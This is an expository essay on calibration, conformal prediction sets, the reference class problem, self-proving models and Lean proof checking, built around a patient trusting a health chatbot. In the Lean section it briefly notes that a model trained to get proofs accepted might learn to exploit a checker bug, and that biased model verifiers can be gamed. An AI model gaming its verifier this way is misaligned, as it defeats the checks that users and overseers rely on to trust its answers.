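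*Confidence as Forecast* (2026), a companion paper by Lee, uses the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare forecasts of whether the interval contains the hatch. Always forecasting 1, which amounts to declaring that it does, has an expected score of 0.5. Always forecasting the stated rate of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. In simulations, forecasts that used the distance between the bubbles scored 0.117. The stated rate is therefore the best forecast for someone who must give the same number every time, but forecasts that use a relevant feature of the data can improve on it.

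Lee recommends using such a feature if it changes coverage in the same way for every possible true value, and otherwise reporting the stated rate. Lee says that most real problems have no such feature, and that for many textbook intervals nothing visible improves on the stated rate. Morey and colleagues are less optimistic, pointing out that even for Student's t interval, a standard interval for an average, wider intervals are more likely to contain the true value.

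Lee also answers the puzzle about nested intervals. Someone who looks at two intervals is using a combined procedure with its own coverage. In simulations with two of the 50% procedures, at least one interval contained the hatch 58.5% of the time. The region between them therefore had a positive probability, but only because one interval sometimes contained the hatch when the other didn't. When the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, the three intervals discussed above have coverage of 5%, 31% and 50%. The contradiction disappears because the first two no longer have a 50% chance of containing the hatch.

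Morey and colleagues and Lee agree more than their titles suggest. Both reject 50% for a rescuer who has seen the distance between the bubbles. They disagree about someone who has seen nothing useful, because Lee still allows that person to use the stated rate of 50%. Lee's argument relies on the Brier score, which is an average over many cases, so it shows which number to report as a policy. It can't show that the number describes anything about one interval beyond its membership of a group.

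### What carries over to prediction sets

With a prediction set, unlike a confidence interval, the right answer changes from question to question, so the weakness in Lee's flu analogy doesn't apply. The patient's question is one of many, each with its own right answer, just as her flu test would be one of many. If she knew only that the service had answered some question, she could reasonably forecast a 90% chance that its set contained the right answer.

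But she knows more than that, including the size of the set, which plays the same role as the distance between the bubbles. A set containing every possible answer is always right and an empty set is always wrong, whatever the distribution of questions, so both meet the strict definition of a relevant subset. In the earlier yes-or-no example, all the two-answer sets were right but only 83% of the one-answer sets were, so the results that looked most precise were the least reliable, as with the submarine.

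The rescuers could compute coverage for each distance because they knew the submarine's length and how the bubbles formed. Nobody has a comparable model of the questions people type into a chatbot. Conformal prediction is attractive because it doesn't need such a model, but without one, developers can't use the theorem of Pawitan and colleagues to rule out relevant subsets. They also can't rule out these subsets by design, since no useful method guarantees coverage at every exact input.

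Lee's rule, applied literally, would then give the patient the stated 90%. The service's coverage for rare diseases is 70%, but it could have been above 90% with a different distribution of questions, so the feature doesn't change coverage in the same direction in every possible case. This would be a poor reason to ignore test results that show 70%. As the previous section showed, using a separate rate for each group lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. However, the 70% is an estimate from labelled questions and has sampling error, while the 90% comes from a theorem.

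### The reference class problem

The patient's question also belongs to many other groups. Suppose the service correctly answers 70% of questions about rare diseases, 93% of questions from people over 65, and 88% of questions about painkillers. She is over 65 and asks about a painkiller for a rare disease. The test data contain only four such questions, and the service answered three correctly.

Each of these figures is a correct frequency for a group she belongs to, but they can't all be her probability. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach, in the twentieth, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that would probably mean rare diseases, but the advice doesn't settle which of two overlapping classes to prefer, or how many cases make the statistics reliable. Alan Hájek has argued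 that the problem also affects other interpretations of probability. Bayesians face a similar choice when they pick a probability distribution before seeing the data.

The choice of group often goes unmentioned. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, says the figure appears to come from a genetic testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The figure was therefore the top of a range for a broad group, and Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her own risk.

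Narrowing the class doesn't lead to a natural stopping point. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer could match him with others by age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and the rate would change with each choice. If the rate settled down as the insurer added more details, it might be reasonable to call the final value Sam's risk. Dawid sees little evidence that it does, and such evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left.

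### From groups to individuals

Dawid calls this reasoning "group to individual" because it starts with frequencies in groups and tries to derive a probability for one member. The best justification for it comes from Bruno de Finetti, who thought of probabilities as a person's betting odds. He proved that if you regard a long series of cases as exchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter to you, you must expect the frequency of successes to settle at some limit. If you learned that limit and nothing else, you should adopt it as your probability for each case.

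A patient who can see no difference between her question and the calibration questions may therefore use their 90% success rate as the probability that her answer is right. But exchangeability in this sense depends on what she knows. Before anyone reads the next question, there is no reason to distinguish it from the others. Once she sees that it concerns a rare disease and that most of the others don't, she has a reason to treat it differently and loses her justification for using 90%.

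Even when exchangeability holds, it can support more than one probability for the same event. In another of Dawid's examples, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose he has failed 10% of his other exams, while 40% of other students fail statistics. Someone who treats Karl's exams as exchangeable could use 10%, and someone who treats the students as exchangeable could use 40%. Someone who knows both figures should combine them, perhaps by estimating Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty, but the two frequencies alone don't determine how to do this.

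### From individuals to groups

Dawid's alternative, "individual to group", begins with a forecaster who gives a probability for every case, and then checks these forecasts against what happens in groups. A weather forecaster might announce a chance of rain each evening. The checks become stricter in stages:

1. Over all days, the average forecast should match the share of days with rain.
2. Among days with the same forecast, such as 30%, the share with rain should match it.
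3. The average forecast should also match the share of rainy days in subsets chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day.
4. The match should hold in every subset that someone could choose using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the first two checks but fails the third, because it rains on all the odd days or on none of them. Multicalibration is a practical version of the fourth check that covers a limited list of groups.

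Dawid proved that the fourth check almost determines the forecasts. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass the check over an endless series of days, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero. Group frequencies can therefore determine individual probabilities, which the group-to-individual approach failed to do.

This doesn't help with a single answer, because changing the forecasts for any finite number of days makes no difference over an endless series. A forecaster could give this patient any number and still pass. Also, no general method is sure to produce forecasts that pass whatever happens.

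The probability also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose one forecaster knows only that each question in a set concerns a rare disease, and says 70% for all of them. Another also knows whether the disease affects the kidneys, and says 50% for the half of the questions where it does and 90% for the rest. Both can be right given what they know, and the second forecaster's numbers average to 70%. With perfect information, every forecast might be 0% or 100%.

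Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this to every probability. A person always decides which facts about a situation to record, then applies a rule to turn them into a number. Even the standard roulette odds depend on ignoring how the croupier spins the wheel. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted results better than those odds and used it successfully in casinos.

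Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but that some risk assessments still deserve more trust than others. If asked whether a prisoner called Cain would be violent after release, he would give his own betting odds, based on everything he knew about Cain and others. Other people could judge those odds by his record on earlier cases. He adds that a forecaster may do better to use less information, since forecasts that use many details are harder to calibrate. A service that reports 70% for all rare diseases may be more trustworthy than one that gives a separate figure for each patient.

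### Reconciling two models that disagree

Two models can both have good records and still give the patient different probabilities. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that people who accept the same data can't leave many such disagreements standing, because the disagreements themselves show where a model is wrong. Their procedure works on labelled cases that neither model saw in training:

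1. Find all the cases on which the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount ε. If these make up less than a chosen share α of all cases, stop.
2. Divide them into cases where model A gives the higher probability and cases where model B does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the actual success rate.
4. Find the combination of model and group with the largest value of (share of cases) × (gap)², and shift that model's predictions in that group by the gap.
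5. Return to the first step with the corrected model.

Suppose A and B each predict the probability that a reply from the health service contains the right answer. They agree on 800 routine questions, but on 200 rare-disease questions A predicts 90% and B predicts 60%. The actual rate for those 200 is 70%. The 30-point disagreement exceeds ε = 0.1, and it affects 20% of the questions, which exceeds α = 0.1, so the procedure makes a correction. A is off by 20 points and B by 10, so it lowers A's predictions for the rare-disease questions to 70%. This reduces A's Brier score over all 1,000 questions by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008.

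As with multicalibration, every correction lowers a Brier score, so the procedure can't go on forever. While the models disagree on at least a share α of cases, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases. The models' average predictions there differ by at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more from the truth. Correcting it lowers its Brier score by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8,

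or half of that after the rounding that the procedure uses. The number of corrections is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two starting scores. If both models start at 0.1, that is 3,200 corrections for the values of α and ε above.

The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), however complicated the models are. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 in the example. Estimating the success rate of one group that makes up a tenth of all cases takes about 1/(αε²), or 1,000. Roth and colleagues consider the extra data requirement small, but having experts mark 100,000 medical answers would be expensive.

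The procedure makes the models' estimates agree to within ε, but they may still be wrong. In the example, A's estimate is now 70% and B's is still 60%. The difference no longer exceeds ε, so the procedure stops with B's estimate 10 points too low. If both estimates had been 90% from the start, the procedure would not have corrected either one.

Roth and colleagues use rain to make their own version of the previous section's argument about two worlds that produce the same data. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half of the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one can tell from past weather which world is real, but if another forecaster started predicting the rainy days correctly, anyone who had said 50% every day would have to admit that their model could be improved. The procedure uses comparisons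 like this and doesn't require the true probabilities.

Roth and colleagues also discuss an objection about a man named Kasey. Suppose two models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. He gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They reply that such cases are few enough for an institution to treat differently. It might refer them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person.

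This is a sensible policy, but someone has to run both models and notice that they disagree about Kasey. The 1% could also easily be mostly one kind of person, such as patients with rare diseases, since they are a small group with little data. And if the labelled cases don't represent the people who use the system, the models could disagree about far more than 1% of users.

Roth and colleagues also describe "contestable" models, which anyone can challenge by naming a group for which the predictions are wrong on average. If the group and the average error are both large enough, the developer has to correct the model. A patients' charity could use this to force the service to lower its figure for rare diseases from 90% to 70%. It couldn't do the same for a single patient, because one outcome can't show that a probability was wrong.

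### Reliability without knowledge

Suppose the patient has found the right reference class and every model gives 95% as the share of replies like hers that are correct. Some philosophers would be inclined to say that if her reply is right and she believes it, she knows that the drug is safe. *Reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Much of what people know comes from sources that are sometimes wrong, such as newspapers and their own memories, so a 5% error rate doesn't by itself rule out knowledge.

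But a high success rate may not be enough either. Suppose someone buys one of 1,000 lottery tickets and concludes that it has lost before hearing the result. This method is right 99.9% of the time, yet many philosophers deny that the person *knows* the ticket has lost. Selling a million tickets would make the belief more likely to be true, but the problem would remain because the person would have believed the same thing if the ticket had won. A newspaper that prints the winning number can provide this knowledge even if it misprints the number more than once in 1,000 times, because what it prints normally depends on which ticket won.

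A model's answers can resemble either the lottery belief or the newspaper report. If drug A is safe for 95% of the people who ask a service about painkillers, the service can be right 95% of the time by recommending drug A to everyone. If the patient is among the 95%, her answer is true, but she would have received the same answer if her disease had made the drug dangerous. Another service might have the same success rate because it looks up each disease and occasionally misreads an entry. The success rates alone don't distinguish the two services, even though only the second service's reply depends on her disease.

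Reliabilists can respond by requiring the process to be reliable in nearby cases, or for people with her disease. They then have to say which process produced her belief. It could be "asking the service", "asking it about painkillers" or "asking it about this disease", and each has its own success rate. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it is the reference class problem again.

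Höltgen makes a related point. If the scores for 100 replies are calibrated on that set and add up to 90, then 90 of the replies are right, but the scores don't show which ones. The total is enough for someone who cares equally about every reply, such as a manager estimating how many complaints to expect. A person who relies on many different forecasts over the years is in a similar position. Höltgen proves that if several methods are each calibrated on their own cases, most large selections from the combined cases are approximately calibrated too.

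That gives the patient some reason to rely on calibrated scores in general, but the argument works only if the many decisions matter about equally. The harm from one dangerous painkiller could outweigh the benefit of dozens of correct weather forecasts. To learn whether this drug is safe for her, she needs evidence that would have been different if the drug were unsafe, such as a current drug leaflet that lists the diseases that make it unsafe to take.

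## Checking the answer itself

For some questions, a user can test the answer directly, and the model's record on other questions then stops mattering. Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. It's easy to confirm that 53 divides both, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, but a larger number might divide them too. The model can rule this out by supplying two more numbers, 1 and −1, because

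1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this total, so it can't be larger than 53.

No such proof exists for a wrong answer. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 passes the division test, but every sum of integer multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so none equals 1. The full test takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and it works equally well however accurate or honest the model is.

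### Soundness for every question

The example comes from Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he wants to know whether this 42 is right. Their solution is a *Self-Proving model*, which gives an answer and then proves it to a *verifier*, a program that a person has written for that type of question. The verifier may ask the model further questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. It must have two properties:

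- *Completeness*: there is a prover that can always get the verifier to accept the right answer, whatever the question.
- *Soundness*: for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the probability that the verifier accepts is at most s, the *soundness error*.

"Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

For the greatest common divisor, s is zero. Other verifiers make random choices and have a small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example in which a model's answer is that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random and shuffles its labels, and the model has to identify which one it was. If the networks are different, a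 powerful enough model can always do this. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the model is right only half the time. A false claim survives 23 rounds with probability 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million. The verifier's random choices must be hidden from the model until it answers, or it could pass every time.

This probability is the fourth of the five readings in the table, because it describes repeated runs on one exact question. Calibration alone can't give a useful guarantee for a single question, but a verifier can, because whoever writes it starts from a definition of the right answer.

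### Training a model to prove its answers

Soundness is a property of the verifier. How often a model manages to prove its answers is an average over questions, which Amit and colleagues call *Verifiability*. They measured it on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, and compared several kinds of training:

- *Transcript Learning* trains the model to imitate examples of proofs that the verifier accepts.
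- *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* has the model write its own proofs and learn from the accepted ones. It works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.
- *Annotated Transcript Learning* adds intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to compute the divisor, to the example proofs.

They then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
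|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier feedback run took over a month on a single graphics processor, while runs with annotated examples took about 75 minutes each.

Every answer with a valid proof was right, because s is zero. A failed check is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. After plain Transcript Learning, 98.8% of answers were right and 60.3% had a valid proof, so 38.5% were right but unproved. Since 39.7% had no valid proof in total, an unproved answer had a 97% chance of being right. Someone whose answer fails the check has only a rate like this to rely on.

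Each skill in this experiment would need its own verifier and trained model. General-purpose models can attempt many kinds of proof, but they often fail. Shu and colleagues gave ten of them 100 tasks, each of which required the model to convince a verifier with a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³ that a true claim was true. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on an average of 62 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra on 41. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so these success rates may be lower than on ordinary problems. Some failures had little to do with mathematics. On the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, Sol failed to complete the proof in eight cases and Terra in seven even though they had found the right method.

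### How far to trust an accepted answer

Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The user wants to know the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which also depends on how many wrong answers reach the verifier. If there are r wrong answers for every right one, and the verifier accepts all the right ones, then

P(wrong | accepted) ≤ rs / (1 + rs).

Suppose the model produces 1,000 wrong answers for every right one, so r = 1,000. With s = 2⁻²³, rs is about 0.000119, so an accepted answer has at most about a 1 in 8,400 chance of being wrong. Before the check, that chance was 99.9%.

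The table compares this verifier with two weaker checkers. The 38% is the lowest rate at which GPT-4.1 approved wrong answers as a judge in Mouzouni's tests. The other columns give the share of accepted answers that are wrong, assuming each checker accepts every right answer.

| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | 1 wrong per 9 right | 1 wrong per 1 right | 1,000 wrong per 1 right |
|---|---|---|---|
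| 38% | 4.1% | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 2⁻²³ | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% | 0.012% |

With the weaker checkers, the user still needs to know the model's success rate on questions like this one, and so has to choose a reference class. That choice barely matters with the strongest checker unless right answers are extremely rare. If the model gave a million wrong answers for each right one, up to 11% of accepted answers could be wrong, and if it never gave a right answer, every accepted answer would be wrong. The success rate stops mattering completely only when the soundness error is exactly zero.

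A low soundness error also makes it safer to try again after a rejection. If a model submits 1,000 wrong answers to the same question, the chance that the verifier accepts any of them is at most 1,000 × 2⁻²³, again about 0.00012. A checker that accepted each wrong answer independently with probability 1% would almost certainly accept at least one.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians already use checks of this kind on answers from AI. Their most popular tool is Lean, a *proof assistant* that dates from 2013. The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks each step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Lean* (2026) that people have to trust only a small part of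 it, the *kernel*, and that others can export a proof and check it independently.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts and that some of the changes repaired proofs.

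According to the mathematics blog Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not. This pattern alone is weak evidence for Lean. The three papers failed because of one shared error, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error had a slightly better than even chance of appearing among them anyway. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

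Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

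Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A reader therefore can't assume that Lean has checked the main theorem just because a paper comes with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

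GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a release from December. OpenAI proved in Lean that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the theorem checked in Lean does not establish.

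Experts can usually spot a mismatch by reading the formal statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Checking a proof by computer can also be hard. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check it until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores.

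The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a formal report, according to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

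Repeating the check doesn't help against such a bug, because the kernel accepts the same bad proof every time. A model trained to get its proofs accepted might also learn to exploit a bug like this. The soundness error therefore covers only part of the risk. If one formal statement in 1,000 failed to match the claim the user cares about, that risk alone would be more than 8,000 times as large as 2⁻²³.

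### Questions without a sound verifier

In theory, interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But each problem needs an exact definition of a right answer, and nobody has one for "this painkiller is safe for this patient". A program could confirm that the current leaflet for drug A doesn't list the patient's disease among the reasons to avoid the drug. She could rely on that result whichever model had recommended the drug. But it wouldn't show that the drug is safe, because the leaflet might be incomplete or she might have another condition she hasn't mentioned.

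People can do some checks themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule written by a language model has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem. This probability comes from the random choice, so it requires no calibration data and applies to this particular schedule. However, fifty independent random checks would miss the conflict 36% of the time, so the organiser would do better to check every requirement once.

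Some tests expose errors much faster. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each test misses a wrong product at most half the time, so five tests, each with a new random list, all miss it at most about 3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes and inadequate replies from the model. Each extra check then gives a true claim another chance to fail. If each round goes smoothly 98% of the time, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing five rounds but only a 63% chance of passing 23.

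A developer might use a second language model as the verifier, since it can examine an answer on any subject. Zhang and colleagues would accept this only if there were a known limit on how often the model passes false claims, whatever the prover does. Ordinary language models have no such limit, and a prover could exploit their biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested how well the idea works without a guarantee. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged individual claims before accepting or rejecting each answer. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 points more than among the rest. These figures imply that roughly half of all the wrong answers were in the accepted group. On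 the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, acceptance by some weaker pairs of models was little evidence that an answer was right, and in some cases accepted answers were right less often than rejected ones.

Acceptance by a language model is therefore a confidence score with only two values, and the developer has to calibrate it like any other.

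## Acting on one answer and reporting its reliability

When no sound check exists, a user has only a success rate to go on and has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. That depends on what is at stake. Suppose the right painkiller is worth 1 unit to the patient, a wrong one costs her 9, and taking nothing leaves her at zero. If a share p of such answers are right, acting on them gains an average of

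p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9,

which is positive only when p is above 90%. More generally, if a wrong answer costs c times what a right one gains, acting pays when p is above c/(1 + c). The break-even rate is 50% if costs and gains are equal, and 99% if a mistake costs 99 times as much.

The success rate p has to be measured among the answers that people act on, so a 90% coverage guarantee may not be enough for this patient. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, only 500 of the 600 one-answer sets were right. Acting on all 600 gains 500 units and loses 900, a net loss of 0.67 units per action. Users would do better to ignore the service, even though its guarantee is valid. In the version with 80 empty sets, 900 of the 920 single answers were right, and acting on them gains an average of 0.78 units per action.

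Confidence scores let each user apply their own break-even rate. As Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, someone who knows only a calibrated score and wants the best average result can do no better than to treat the score as the true probability. More specific scores can still improve that result. Suppose that users, like the patient, gain 1 unit by acting on a right answer and lose 9 by acting on a wrong one. If the health service gave 1,000 answers and printed 0.90 on each, these users would break even by acting on all of them. If it printed 0.95 on the 800 routine answers and 0.70 on the rest, they could act only on the routine ones and gain 760 − 9 × 40 = 400 units. Hullman and colleagues add that a calibrated score may be the wrong probability for someone who knows something the model doesn't, such as a patient who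 forgot to mention her kidney disease.

### Guarding against the worst answer in the set

A prediction set gives no probabilities for its members, so a user can't calculate an average gain from it. She can instead find the worst result each action could have if the truth is in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. This is called the *max-min rule*.

Suppose the set for an undiagnosed patient contains diseases 1 and 2 but not disease 3. The table shows how much she would lose in each case.

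| Action | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 (not in the set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take drug A | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Take drug B | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Wait for a doctor | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Within the set, the worst losses are 8, 5 and 7, so she takes drug B. If the set contains her disease, she loses no more than 5. With 90% coverage, at least 90% of patients who follow the rule will therefore lose no more than the worst loss calculated for them.

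Kiyani and colleagues proved that, for error levels below 50%, this is the best rule for a risk-averse user who knows only the sets and wants the strongest such limit on her loss. They also proved that a risk-averse user does as well with a set designed for the decision as with the full probabilities. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) restates this conclusion. However, the best design gives less coverage to patients for whom higher coverage would mean a much worse choice of action, while keeping the average at 90%.

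The max-min rule also ignores how bad things are when the set misses. If the patient has disease 3, drug B costs her 100. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore consider the average loss. In the worst case that 90% coverage allows, the truth is the worst outcome in the set 90% of the time and the worst outcome outside it 10% of the time. The average loss is then

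worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss in the set),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. With α = 0.1, this gives 8.2 for drug A, 14.5 for drug B and 7 for waiting, so she should wait. With 99% coverage, the figure for drug B falls to 5.95 and it becomes the best choice again. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) adapts the approach to decisions made one after another.

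Wang and Dobriban derived their formula by assuming 90% coverage for every exact input, which they acknowledge is generally impossible to guarantee. In practice they use ordinary sets with marginal coverage, and this reduced critical mistakes in their experiments, which included medical diagnosis. But the assumption can matter a lot. In the yes-or-no example, the payoffs above are equivalent to a loss of 0 for a right action, 10 for a wrong one and 1 for doing nothing. A user who follows the max-min rule acts on every one-answer set, however bad a mistake would be, because the rule ignores the possibility that the answer is wrong. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives acting a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as doing nothing. The actual average loss from acting is 1.67, because 16.7% of the single answers are wrong.

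### Coverage for the action taken

A developer can avoid this problem by guaranteeing coverage separately for each action. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but unsafe when it leads to surgery. Under the paper's guarantee, the sets that lead to each action, including surgery, must contain the truth at least 90% of the time. In the yes-or-no example, people take or avoid the drug only after a one-answer set, so at most 60 of those 600 sets could miss the truth, instead of 100. A user with 9-to-1 stakes would then at least break even.

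Separate thresholds for fixed groups don't guarantee coverage for each action, because changing a prediction set can change the action and so move the case to another group. Zhu and colleagues' calibration method accounts for this, but it works only for a limited list of actions. It can also be too cautious, assigning borderline cases a safe default when a more specialised action would have been better. Even with 90% coverage among everyone told to take a drug, coverage could be much lower for those with rare diseases.

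So far, the action hasn't affected the outcome the model predicts. A patient has the same disease whichever drug she takes, but her pain next week depends on the drug. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, study this case, in which each drug needs its own prediction set. Even if each drug's set has 90% coverage, coverage can be lower for the drug a patient chooses. Suppose the set for drug A is too optimistic for 10% of patients, and the set for drug B is too optimistic for a different 10%. If patients choose the drug whose set looks better, all of these patients may choose the drug with the overoptimistic set, so 20% of patients would have outcomes outside the set. Zheng and Jin instead require coverage for the outcome of whichever drug the max-min rule selects. They present a method that achieves this and test it in simulations and on data from an email-marketing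 experiment.

### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks succeed only if several answers are right. Suppose a model plans treatments in ten steps, each with 99% coverage. In 1,000 plans there are 10,000 steps and about 100 misses. Those misses could fall in 100 different plans, leaving 900 with no misses, or in ten plans that miss at every step, leaving 990. Without further assumptions, the developer can promise only that 90% of plans will have no misses, because the chance of at least one miss in a plan can be as high as the sum of the chances for each step, 10 × 1%.

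If each step of a ten-step plan has 99% coverage, the chance of no misses is at least 90%, and assuming that the steps are independent raises it only to 90.4%. With 90% coverage at each step, the ten error levels add up to 100%, so without independence there is no guarantee that any plan will be free of misses. Even with independent steps, only about 35% of plans would have no misses.

The developer needs 99.9% coverage at each step to promise 99% for the whole plan, which requires at least 999 calibration questions per step. Calibrating on complete plans is often easier. The developer gives each plan the highest nonconformity score among its ten steps and applies the usual rank formula to these scores. A 99% target then requires at least 99 complete plans. The steps can depend on each other, as long as the plans are exchangeable.

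The risks of unlucky calibrations add up too. If each of ten separate thresholds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%.

### How people use prediction sets

Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who wants the best average result has no single best way to use a prediction set. Suppose a doctor thinks diagnoses A, B and C have chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a 95% prediction set containing B and C. She might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to her earlier beliefs, giving 63% for B and 32% for C and leaving 5% for A. Another doctor might ignore A and consider B and C equally likely. Both could be wrong, because the actual chances depend on how often the system returns this set when each diagnosis is true, which neither doctor knows.

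How much people gain from a set also depends on how well they can pick the right answer from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer when the set contains it and someone who picks at random. The expert's accuracy equals the coverage. With 90% coverage and three answers in every set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the random picker 30%.

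*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. The tasks were to name objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in Reddit comments, and classify names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets. Participants shown a set knew its coverage, which was about the same for both kinds of set, and could choose an answer outside it.

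Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than the top three answers on all three tasks. The table gives the size of the improvement as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Coverage | Answers per conformal set | Participants' answers that came from the set | Accuracy of the model alone | Improvement over top three (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
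| Objects | 94% | 1.68 | 95% | 83% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.49 | 92% | 67% | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.82 | 99% | 91% | 0.7 |

Compared with no help, the improvement was larger, with d between 0.8 and 1.0. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

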